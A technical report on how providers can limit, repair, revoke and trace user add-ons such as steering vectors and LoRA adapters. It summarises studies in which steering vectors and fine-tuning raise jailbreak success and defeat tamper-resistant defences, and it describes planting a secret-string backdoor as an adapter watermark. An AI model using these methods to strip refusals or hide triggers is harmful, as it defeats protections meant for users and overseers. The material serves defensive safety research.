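Editing vectors and restricting users' choices work only when the provider's server applies the add-on. A change to the base model stays in the weights, so it also affects people who download them.

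### Capping the length

The simplest limit is on length. If a user's vector v at strength α would move the hidden state further than a limit L, the server shrinks the move to that limit:

shift = αv × min(1, L / |αv|)

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, did not set out to test a cap, but their results suggest what one might achieve. They made vectors for three traits (accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness) and added them to three chat models at several strengths. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, and the researchers sent them in seven ways: as written, in three fixed jailbreak templates, and through three automated attacks. Averaged over all the traits and attacks, steering raised the attack success rate by this many percentage points:

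| Model | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.2 | 17.8 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Halving the strength removed about half of the increase for the Qwen models and four fifths of it for Llama. But even at half strength, Qwen 14B's rate nearly doubled, from 9.0% to 17.2%. A cap on length therefore reduces the harm, but the provider still doesn't know what length would be safe.

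It is harder to say how much a cap would hurt users, because Li and Kasneci compared the intended effects only at full strength. Some users might lose little, and a moderate cap could even improve answers, since Bas and Novak found that answers got steadily worse as strength rose.

L should probably be a fraction of the typical hidden-state length at the layer in question, because hidden states are much longer at some layers and in some models than in others. The random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues found harmful were about three quarters of that length, so a cap of one tenth would have ruled them out at that strength. The cap also has to cover negative strengths, because at −1.5 the average attack success rate rose by 9.0 points for Llama, although it fell for both Qwen models.

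LoRA adapters have no single length, but the provider can limit the largest singular value σ₁ of the change BA, because

|BAx| ≤ σ₁|x|

for every input x. Multiplying B by a number below 1 lowers σ₁ by the same factor. None of the studies here tested how much harm that would prevent, or how much personalisation would survive.

### Removing a harmful component

Length ignores direction, and a short vector that points straight away from refusal can do more harm than a longer one that doesn't. A server can instead remove the part of v that lies along a harmful direction r. If r has length 1, the edited vector is

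v* = v − r(r·v)

This is a projection, and it leaves v* at right angles to r.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers. The first measures refusal along the standard refusal direction, r = (1, 0), and the second measures friendliness. A user's vector is v = (−3, 4), so it adds 4 to friendliness and takes 3 from refusal. Then r·v = −3, and

v* = (−3, 4) + 3(1, 0) = (0, 4)

All of the friendliness remains, and the vector no longer changes the first number.

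Suppose the model's decision to refuse actually depends on a slightly different direction, s = (0.8, −0.6). The original vector moved the state by s·v = −4.8 along s. The edited vector still moves it by −2.4, so the edit removed only half of the harmful push. Projecting s out of the original vector instead gives (0.84, 1.12). If the server stretches that back to the original length of 5, it becomes (3, 4), which keeps the full 4 of friendliness and has no effect along s.

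Something like this seems to happen in real models. Li and colleagues found that removing the standard refusal direction from a trait vector leaves most of the damage in place. A particular vector may disturb some other direction more than the standard one.

### CAST: searching for the right direction

Li and Kasneci's method, CAST (Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering), searches for a separate direction to remove from each vector. The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it to meet three objectives.

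The main one is safety. On harmful requests, the model with the edited vector should be at least as likely to begin with words such as "cannot" or "sorry" as the model with no vector. The second objective is to keep the intended effect, so on prompts about the trait, the model's next-token probabilities should stay close to those under the original vector. The third is to avoid false refusals, which means that harmless requests should not become more likely to get a refusal than they were without steering. In symbols, the search tries to

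minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε and L_false ≤ 0

where each L measures how badly the edited vector fails an objective and ε is the loss of effect that the provider will tolerate. If a candidate breaks one of the two limits, the search gives that limit more weight in the next step. CAST also stretches the edited vector back to its original length.

The table shows attack success rates at full strength. The average covers all three traits and seven ways of sending the requests, and the worst case is the combination of trait and sending method with the highest rate.

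| | Qwen 7B, average | Qwen 7B, worst | Qwen 14B, average | Qwen 14B, worst | Llama 8B, average | Llama 8B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 43.5% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 63.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 35.9% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

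Removing the standard direction helped Qwen 14B noticeably but did little for the other two models. With CAST, both Qwen models gave fewer unsafe answers on average than with no vector. This is possible because the safety objective keeps rewarding extra refusals of harmful requests after the model is back to its original level.

The search used only the fixed templates and plain requests, but the improvement carried over to the automated attacks. For Qwen 14B at 1.5 times the normal strength, the original vectors raised one automated attack's success rate by 47.7 points, while the edited vectors raised it by 1.4 points.

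Li and Kasneci say that no combination of model, strength and attack ended up more than 5 points above the unsteered model, but this holds only for averages over the three traits. With the vector for accepting correction at 1.5 times the normal strength, CAST cut Llama's increase over its unsteered rate under prefix injection from 47.2 points to 12.5. That is a large reduction, but a provider shouldn't treat 5 points as a guarantee for each user.

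Users would lose little personalisation. On average, the edited vectors had 105% of the intended effect for Qwen 7B, 113% for Llama and 88% for Qwen 14B. The figures above 100% may partly come from stretching the vectors back to full length. The largest loss was for Qwen 14B at positive strengths, where about three quarters of the effect remained.

The edited vectors also caused few extra false refusals. On ordinary instructions, they raised the rate by at most half a point over the original vectors. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the largest increase was about 4 points, in a case where the original vector had made Llama refuse less than usual. But when the researchers dropped the search's limit on false refusals for one Llama vector, the rate on harmless requests rose by 13 points, and when they also dropped the limit on the intended effect, it rose by 50.

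### Whose vectors can CAST repair?

CAST assumes that the vector has a legitimate effect worth keeping. The provider needs prompts that bring out this effect, and the search then separates it from the damage to refusals. The assumption fits a user who wanted a more concise assistant and accidentally weakened its refusals. Li and Kasneci tested a conciseness vector on Qwen 7B. It raised the average attack success rate by 8.0 points before editing and lowered it by 12.3 points afterwards, and the answers stayed just as short.

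If a user made a vector to stop refusals, its intended effect is the harm, so the search can't both preserve the effect and restore safety. The provider could search for safety alone, but Li and Kasneci didn't test vectors of this kind, and rejecting such a vector is simpler than repairing it.

The search is also slow, taking about 90 minutes on one GPU for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, far longer than making the vector. Repairing a million users' vectors would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours.

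A provider could save work by finding one direction and removing it from every user's vector. The directions that CAST found for different traits overlapped, with cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen 7B and removed the result from a sycophancy vector that had not been used to find them. The vector's average effect on attack success fell from +10.6 points to +4.7, while a full search for that vector brought it to −5.5. Removing the shared direction therefore undid a bit more than half of the increase, with almost no extra work per user. A provider could do this for every vector and run the full search only for those that many people use.

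A provider can easily apply the same edit to part of a LoRA adapter. For a matrix whose output goes straight into the hidden state, replacing B with B − r(rᵀB) stops the adapter from writing along r at that point. Later layers might still rebuild what the edit removed, and there is no evidence here that the edit would make adapters safer.

### Letting users choose within a fixed space

A provider can decide in advance which directions users may move in, instead of accepting a finished vector and repairing it. A user code then sets only how far to move along each direction. Personal adapters have a lot in common, so this restriction is less severe than it would be if every user needed something different.

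Sui and colleagues measured how much. They took the personal LoRA adapters of one group of users, found the 32 output directions that those adapters used most, and checked how much of other users' adapters lay along the same directions. Their measure was energy, the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the weight change ΔW. If the columns of a matrix Q are the shared directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then

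share of energy = ‖QᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖·‖² is that sum of squares. For instance, an update of (3, 4) has an energy of 25, and the direction (1, 0) captures 9 of it, or 36%.

The 32 directions make up 0.8% of the available dimensions but captured between 54.1% and 67.9% of the energy of unseen users' updates, depending on the task. Random sets of 32 directions captured only 0.78%. Not all of the overlap reflects what people have in common, because directions learned from random groupings of the same size also captured much of the energy. Directions learned from real users captured 14 to 21 percentage points more than those did.

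Sui and colleagues built LINEUP on this result. It has a bank of 32 shared components, each a small change to the weights. LINEUP uses the user's history to select candidates and the current request to determine how to mix four of them. It then makes a final correction to the hidden state using the eight numbers in the user code. Like the matrix V, the bank comes from other users' data and stays fixed.

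This restriction did not weaken personalisation on the paper's six tasks, and LINEUP beat the much larger private adapters on all of them. It chose the right category for a news article 82.2% of the time, compared with 80.1% for private adapters. With only one past record per user, accuracy was 80.6% for LINEUP and 79.3% for private adapters. Most of the benefit came from the shared components. On a film-tagging task, removing the whole correction step, including the eight numbers, lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 63.4%.

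These are narrow tasks, though, and the researchers trained a separate bank for each one. A general assistant must handle requests that the provider didn't foresee. A user who needs something unusual, such as a rare dialect, might find that no combination of the provider's directions produces it.

### Could a provider test the space once for everyone?

A fixed space has an obvious attraction for safety, although it is an inference and not a result. When each user brings a different vector, the provider has to check each one. If every user chooses a point in the same space, the provider could test the space once and accept any code within it. It could also remove a harmful direction from the shared matrix V:

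V* = V − r(rᵀV)

Then no code could move the hidden state along r at that layer. Limiting the code's size would also cap the total shift.

The provider still can't test every possible code, since the eight numbers can vary continuously. A coarse grid with five settings per number has 5⁸ = 390,625 codes. At 330 test requests per code, that is 129 million answers, less than half of what testing a million separate add-ons would take. Three settings per number would take only about 2.2 million answers, but could easily miss a harmful code between grid points. It would probably be better to search for the worst code directly, using the same kind of training that normally finds a user's best one.

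The provider would have to test LINEUP's bank as well as the codes. There are 35,960 ways to choose four components from 32, and the weights on the four can vary too.

Morris and colleagues' maths results suggest that even a few numbers can have a large effect. If the shared matrix contains a direction that weakens refusals, every user can reach it.

Nobody appears to have tested the safety of such a space. Sui and colleagues say that separating the shared parts from the individual codes offers a basis for "targeted auditing", but their main experiments measure only personalisation. Chen and colleagues also evaluate their shared space for personalisation, though their design could help with safety. During training, a penalty keeps users' codes close to a standard bell curve around zero, so a provider could reject codes that lie unusually far out. Their system also computes each code from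 a few of the user's past interactions. If the provider accepts only the interactions and computes the code itself, the user has much less room to pick a harmful one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Anyone who has the weights can ignore caps, edits and fixed spaces, so a developer that plans to release a model has to build its protection into the weights. The most direct way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a small add-on has nothing to expose.

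*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

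They then tried to teach the missing knowledge back with 305 million tokens of text on the removed topics. Two of the four attempts on each model used LoRA adapters. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected after the main training.

Harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals, did not restore the knowledge either. Steering-like changes to the hidden states raised scores on a multiple-choice test, but not on a version that hid the options from the model. The researchers suspect the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

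Filtering limits what a model knows, but users can still supply the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about the removed topics well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. An extra safety method blocked this, but no combination of defences held up against both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences but recommends combining it with others.

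Data filtering is also cheap to undo for someone with the right data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences. This made the models worse on viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance at every model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with size, but the largest model needed only about $80 of GPU time.

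Ten thousand steps is therefore a weaker barrier than it sounds. The main obstacle may be finding suitable data and knowing how to use it, but neither study measured how hard that is. A steering vector is probably too small to supply the missing knowledge, so a provider that hosts a filtered model would be better protected if it accepted only vectors than if it also accepted adapters.

### Suppressing knowledge during training

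A newer idea is to use the removed documents as examples of what the model should be bad at. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

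They measured how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of one trained on everything.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

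The ratio rises quickly with size, which is encouraging because today's models are hundreds of times larger than the biggest one here. But two million tokens is only about fifteen to twenty novels' worth of text. The target was also the ability to predict medical articles. On medical questions, the suppressed models kept an advantage over ordinary filtering until the end of fine-tuning, but by then they were no better protected than models with a finer filter that removes individual tokens.

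All these methods make the model less useful to users in some way, because harmful and useful knowledge overlap. Whole-document filters discard good text along with the bad, a problem that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses by filtering individual tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering alone raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44, suppression by 0.59 and token filtering by 1.01, though biology was not the target. A higher loss means the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The loss on general questions rose by only 0.03 with filtering and 0.16 with suppression.

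A filtered model may answer badly instead of refusing, and a biology student might not notice. A personal adapter of ordinary size and purpose wouldn't fix that, because the model never learned the missing material. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users' requests draw on a database of that material, while denying everyone else access to it.

### Training refusals to last

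*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for filtering out whole fields of science or engineering, but filtering seems not to give lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. It is also unclear how to filter out knowledge of hacking without losing the knowledge needed to defend against it.

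For those cases, developers have tried to make the refusals themselves harder to remove. One method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), practises against simulated attacks. At each step, it fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, checks how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will resist better. Roughly, it looks for weights θ that minimise

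average harm after attacking θ + λ × loss of ordinary ability

where λ sets how much ordinary ability matters.

These methods have done poorly in independent tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with defences of this type, and tried 40 settings for each kind on each model. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under at least one kind of modification, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that changes that took little compute and no fine-tuning raised attack success rates on defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. It also found that the defences generally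 made ordinary answers worse.

Casper and colleagues point out that developers often report that a defence withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. Models with longer-lasting defences tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency. A provider that hosts its model has little reason to accept that loss, because it can cap or edit one user's vector without making the model worse for anyone else.

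## Can a provider revoke an add-on?

A provider may need to stop an add-on that people already use, because a later test found a backdoor in it or because its owner wants it removed. The provider can refuse to load the add-on, delete the stored copy, close the user's account, or retire the base model that the add-on works with.

A provider can refuse to load an add-on but keep the file, which lets it reverse the decision later. It can also delete the file, though anyone with another copy can restore it. Closing an account stops one person from using any add-on. Retiring a base model disables every add-on made for it, even though nearly all of them may be harmless.

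| Arrangement | Refuse to load | Delete the stored copy | Close the account | Retire the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider trains and keeps the add-on | Ends its use | Ends its use for good | Ends this user's access | Ends all use |
| Provider trains it, user may download it | Ends its use on the provider's machines | Leaves the user's copy | Ends hosting and further downloads | Ends all use if the base weights are closed |
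| User sends it with each request | Works if the server recognises it | Achieves little, since the user can resend it | Works until the user opens another account | Ends all use if the base weights are closed |
| User runs it at home and calls the provider for the base layers | Impossible, since the provider never loads it | Nothing to delete | Works until the user opens another account | Ends all use if the base weights are closed |
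| User runs everything on open weights | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Closing the user's account or retiring the base model can revoke an add-on even if the provider has never seen it, but neither stops a user who has the base weights.

### Lists of permitted adapters

A server can refuse only the add-ons it can recognise. In vLLM, users can normally choose only adapters that the operator listed when starting the server. The server can also fetch an adapter from Hugging Face when a request names one it hasn't loaded, but only from repositories the operator has listed. vLLM's documentation describes these downloads as insecure and unsuitable for production.

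The files behind a listed name or repository can change. For example, one vLLM option replaces an adapter's weights but keeps its name, which is useful when a training run keeps updating the adapter. To keep its test results valid, the provider should therefore list a fingerprint of each file (a short code computed from the contents) and check it at every load.

Fingerprints work better for permitting files than for banning them. Any change to a file changes its fingerprint, so a user can get around a list of banned files by altering one slightly. A list of permitted files prevents this because it blocks any file not on it. But the provider must then approve every new add-on, which is a lot of work if a million users retrain theirs every week. A provider that trains the add-ons itself can add each one to the list when it makes it.

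The serving software described on AMD's *LoRA Adapters* page is stricter. Each service can read only the adapters on its own list, and each adapter belongs to a single base model. By default, the operator can't edit the list after creating the service. In a second mode, the operator can remove an adapter at any time, and the server should then drop it without a restart. The status report covers only the files on disk, so it doesn't show whether the model has stopped using a revoked adapter.

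Unloading an adapter can also leave a copy behind. The software described in NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* documentation keeps downloaded adapters in a cache, so a provider that has to delete one should check the cache too.

Permission to use an add-on can depend on the user as well as the file. In *Enable secure LLM inferencing over protected enterprise content with access-controlled LoRA adapters*, Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues describe an IBM support team with two invented engineers. Alice may use adapters trained on manuals for mainframes and Power servers, and Charlie may use one for storage systems. A gateway checks the user's permissions before the model runs, and it can pick the best permitted adapter for each question. If Charlie asks about mainframes, the base model answers without the mainframe adapter. When the gateway picks the adapter, the response always gives the base model's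 name, so only the operator's logs and usage records show which adapter ran.

That design could hide a revocation from the user. Someone whose personal adapter no longer loaded would still get fluent answers, and might notice only that the answers had become less personal. It would be more honest for the provider to show an error message when an adapter doesn't load.

If the server applies an add-on separately from the base weights, the provider can revoke it by leaving it out. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which compares ways of adapting models, rates steering as highly reversible. Removing an adapter that has been merged into the weights takes more work because the provider has to restore the original matrices. In either case, text already generated with the add-on stays in the conversation and can influence later answers.

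### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. These are the main dates on OpenAI's deprecations page:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI gives notice that it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions |
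| 6 January 2027 | Training ends for all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | The four models shut down, along with every model that customers fine-tuned from them |

A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the January deadline will therefore have about a week to use the result. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers can't retrain on it through the fine-tuning service. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it won't add new models to the service while winding it down.

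Sawers also quotes the company's email to developers, which says that OpenAI sees fewer uses for fine-tuning because newer models are much better at following instructions and formats, and "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Neither reason is about safety. The deprecations page says that OpenAI retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but that is a general remark and doesn't explain the end of fine-tuning.

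Some customers objected on the company's forum. In the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money and computing spent on a GPT-4.1 mini model would be wasted, and complained about the small choice of base models. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, another said that prompts and retrieved documents weren't enough to give a fictional character a consistent personality. A third, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. A few posts can't show how common these problems are, but the complaint about fictional characters is a fair reply to OpenAI's argument, because better prompting doesn't help a customer whose task still needs training.

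The notice period is the main protection these customers have. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 got exactly six months' notice. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months, although they seem to belong in the six-month group, and OpenAI gives no reason on the page. One customer in the thread about the winding down had predicted six months for GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

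Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models and plans to keep fine-tuned versions running longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) said that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o would run until 31 March 2027, and those of GPT-4.1 for a year after training on it ends. Customers moving from OpenAI would have to bring their training data and train again. For GPT-4o, Microsoft stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 31 March 2026, five weeks before OpenAI announced its closure. Customers will lose a fine-tuned model when it is shut down, but they can start again on another model if they kept their training examples.

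### A package built for deletion

Deleting a user's adapter is easy, but it isn't enough if the provider has also trained the shared model on that user's data. No method can remove one person's influence from shared weights both reliably and with little compute. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping personal data out of the shared weights.

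Their system has a fixed base model, four shared LoRA adapters (for security, code, data queries and general tasks), and a 2 to 5 MB package for each user. The package contains the user's preferences among the four subjects, steering vectors for three layers, and a small personal LoRA adapter of rank 4. Training on a user's data changes only that user's package.

When a question arrives, a router decides how much of each shared adapter to use, and the user's list b shifts the mix:

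wᵢ = max(w₀ᵢ + λbᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(w₀ⱼ + λbⱼ, 0)

Here w₀ is the router's mix and λ limits the user's influence. Suppose the router's mix is 0.3 security and 0.7 code, the user's list has +0.4 for security and −0.2 for code, and λ is 0.5. Adding λ times the user's values to the router's mix gives 0.5 and 0.6, which rescale to about 0.45 security and 0.55 code. The server then adds the personal adapter and the steering vectors, and the model generates its answer.

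To delete a user, the system first checks that it can answer without the package. Then it overwrites the package with zeros, removes it, and logs the event. The check compares two sets of answers to general questions. The model writes one set with the package left out, and the other is a stored set from the model without any personalisation. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

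where p(t) and q(t) are the shares of token t in the two sets. D is zero if the shares are identical. Because the model picks tokens partly at random, D is above zero even for two sets made in exactly the same way. That noise was about 0.15, and the researchers accepted any result up to twice as high.

By this standard, 82% of 476 comparisons passed for Phi-3.5 mini and 89% of 490 passed for Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't mean that 11 to 18% of deletions failed. Both sets of answers come from the same shared weights with no package loaded, and Schneider and colleagues attribute the failures to randomness in the answers. The pass rate depends heavily on how much noise they allow:

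| Allowed difference, as a multiple of the noise | Phi-3.5 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 60% |
| 2 | 82% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 93% | 98% |
| 3 | 97% | 99% |

The researchers also argue that the passes and failures form two groups with nothing in between, but the table doesn't support this. Most of the failures pass when the multiple rises from 2 to 2.5, so they were only just over the limit. They look like the upper end of ordinary noise, which is also a better explanation for the researchers' purposes.

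More seriously, the check runs before the deletion, so it would give the same result if someone forgot to delete the package or if a backup survived. It would also miss personal data that had got into the shared adapters, because both sets of answers come from a model that uses them. It can mainly catch a software fault that leaves part of the package running. Confidence that the data is gone has to come from the design and from a record of every copy, including copies of the conversations and examples used to build the package.

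The experiments used four invented users with different interests, and the researchers measured personalisation mostly by counting keywords and shared words. The separation doesn't depend on those choices, but the tests provide little evidence of how useful a package this small would be to a real person.

### Whose power is it?

A provider can withdraw an add-on against the user's wishes, using the same command that deletes it when the user asks for erasure under a legal right. Schneider and colleagues call deletion a dual-use capability because it can just as easily remove other content or proprietary knowledge. Keeping all of a user's personalisation in one directory makes both uses easier, and the method does not require the user's consent.

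The two uses of revocation have different standards of success. A user who wants erasure needs the provider to delete every copy it holds, but doesn't mind keeping a copy at home. A provider that wants to stop a harmful add-on can block the file from loading on its servers without erasing anything, though the user's copy at home may defeat the effort.

They can also conflict, because someone who made a harmful adapter could remove the evidence by asking for its erasure before anyone inspects it. The log in this system records the deletion, the result of the check and the time, but not what was in the package. A provider could add the file's fingerprint to the log, which would let it recognise an exact copy later without keeping the personal data.

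Schneider and colleagues point out that collecting everything in one package also makes theft easier. Both of their base models have open weights, so a thief could load a stolen package on a local copy of the model, and deleting the original package would not prevent that.

### Does an add-on survive a new base model?

Retiring a base model permanently removes an add-on only if nobody can move it to another model. User codes are probably the hardest add-ons to move without the provider's help, because they depend on its shared matrix.

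Soft prompts don't transfer by themselves either. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) explains that the vectors may have the wrong length for the new model, and even when the length is right, the same position in two models' spaces may not have the same meaning. Replacing each vector with the nearest word doesn't help. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) did move soft prompts between models by translating them through a space of relative positions.

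How well a LoRA adapter works after an update depends on how much the base model has changed. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied personal adapters on phones, where a system update can replace the base model. It tested how well models predicted the tags that 19 people gave to films. When Qwen3 4B was updated to a version with the same architecture, the old adapters still loaded, but average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%. An adapter with no personal training scored 44.5%, so about half of the benefit of personalisation survived. The update also changed 23% of the answers that had been right.

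In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B after further training on scientific papers, product reviews and news. An old adapter did worse on each updated model than on the original, but better than no adapter. They combined the adapter with a LoRA-sized version of the base model's change and adjusted the strength of each. Accuracy on a news-sorting task rose from 35.6% with both at normal strength to 77.2% with the adapter at 1.9 and the base model's change at 0.6.

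Retraining is more expensive. Xu and colleagues estimate that updating 2,000 adapters would take 8,000 GPU-hours, at four hours each. A provider that updates its base model without paying for retraining will weaken its users' add-ons, even if it never decided to revoke any.

An old adapter usually doesn't fit a new generation of models. Qwen3.5, for example, has fewer layers than Qwen3, and three quarters of its attention layers are of a different type. Chen, Ni and colleagues tried a published method for converting an adapter's weights on another upgrade, from Phi-3.5 mini to Phi-4 mini. The new model's accuracy was 8.9% with the converted adapter and 26.3% with no adapter. They had to write the code from the published equations, so the inventors' own version might do better. Other methods need preparation. LoRA-X, for example, can move only adapters trained under its constraint from the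 start, according to *GRAFT* (2026).

*Heirloom* copies the behaviour instead of the weights. Before the phone discards the old model, it uses that model to predict the probability of each of 15 tags for the film descriptions still on the phone. The phone then trains a new adapter to give the same probabilities. This doesn't require the tags the user originally chose. If the phone has no descriptions left, the new base model can generate some.

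| Film-tagging accuracy | Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3 4B to Qwen3.5 4B | Phi-3.5 mini to Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with the personal adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model with a non-personal adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| New adapter copied using the user's film descriptions | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| New adapter copied using invented descriptions | 53.1% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
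| New adapter trained on the user's own tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

Almost all of the personalisation carried over, and even with invented descriptions the loss was only about one to two points. For the 4-billion-parameter upgrade, copying from stored descriptions took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery. In a headline-writing test, the new adapter, trained only on the old model's text, recovered 78% of the benefit of personalisation on the smaller Qwen upgrade and slightly more than 100% on the larger one. Retraining on the user's own headlines still did better.

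A customer of a hosted model could try something similar before a shutdown, by collecting the fine-tuned model's answers and training another model on them, if the contract allows it. A notice period gives customers time to save what they made, but the owner of a harmful add-on gets the same time, so retirement is a poor way to get rid of harmful behaviour. A provider with a safety reason would have to cut off access at once, and OpenAI's policy allows faster action in such cases.

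Steering vectors for broad traits can also be transferred between models. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) describes a direction by its cosines with the hidden states that a model produces on 300 ordinary prompts. The result is a list of 300 numbers for any model, whatever its hidden width, so Kim and Han can average the lists from several models. To rebuild the direction in a new model, they run the same prompts through it, multiply each hidden state by the matching number in the list, and add the results.

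In one experiment, a refusal direction in Mistral 7B was rebuilt from four other model families. Going from the strongest subtraction of this direction to the strongest addition raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on one set of requests and by 43 and 46 on two others. A random vector had almost no effect. In some settings the rebuilt direction produced more refusals than one made from Mistral itself. Gemma's directions were unlike those of the other four families, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.19 to them, compared with 0.79 among those four.

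Other attempts to transfer steering vectors between models have also had mixed results. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where their effects mostly followed the same trends as in the original models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), transferred vectors made a model answer in some languages but not others, and were less effective at making it follow formatting instructions. Transferring a vector, like making one from scratch, requires access to the model's hidden states, so the provider of a closed model can normally prevent it.

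### Downloaded adapters on open weights

When a user has downloaded both an adapter and an open-weight base model, nobody can recall either. If Meta withdrew Llama 2, existing copies would still run with the adapters made for it.

The support engineers' gateway has the same gap. The adapters in that tutorial are on Hugging Face, so Charlie could download the mainframe adapter and run it on a laptop if he also had access to the base model. That is harmless in a demonstration built from published manuals, but an adapter trained on confidential documents would have to stay behind the gateway from the beginning.

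Such an adapter doesn't stop working over time either, because the user's base model changes only if the user replaces it. Some people may switch to a better model, but they can keep the old one long enough to train a new adapter from its answers, as the phones did.

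## Can an adapter be watermarked and traced to its maker?

Even when nobody can recall a downloaded adapter, its owner or the site that published it may want to know where people are using it. Suppose an illustrator sells a LoRA adapter that makes an image model draw in her style, and a picture in that style appears in an advertisement. She wants to know whether her adapter produced the picture. If the picture is harmful, the site may want to know who made the adapter that produced it. A newspaper may only want to know whether AI made the picture.

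Each of these questions needs different evidence. A digital signature can link an adapter file to its maker, but the picture doesn't contain the file. A watermark is a pattern that someone hides in a model or its output and can detect later. Depending on where the pattern is, it may identify an adapter, a customer, or only the company whose model produced the output.

### LoRAGuard: testing a suspect model

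*LoRAGuard* (Lv, Xiahou and colleagues, 2025) gives owners a way to test whether someone else's model contains their adapter. The owner trains a backdoor into the adapter so that it gives a fixed answer whenever the input contains a secret string. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it that string and checks for the answer.

People sometimes subtract an adapter instead of adding it, for example to make a model forget a skill. Subtraction reverses everything in the adapter, so an ordinary planted behaviour disappears. LoRAGuard therefore combines the useful adapter T with two marks, P and N:

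ΔW = T + P − N

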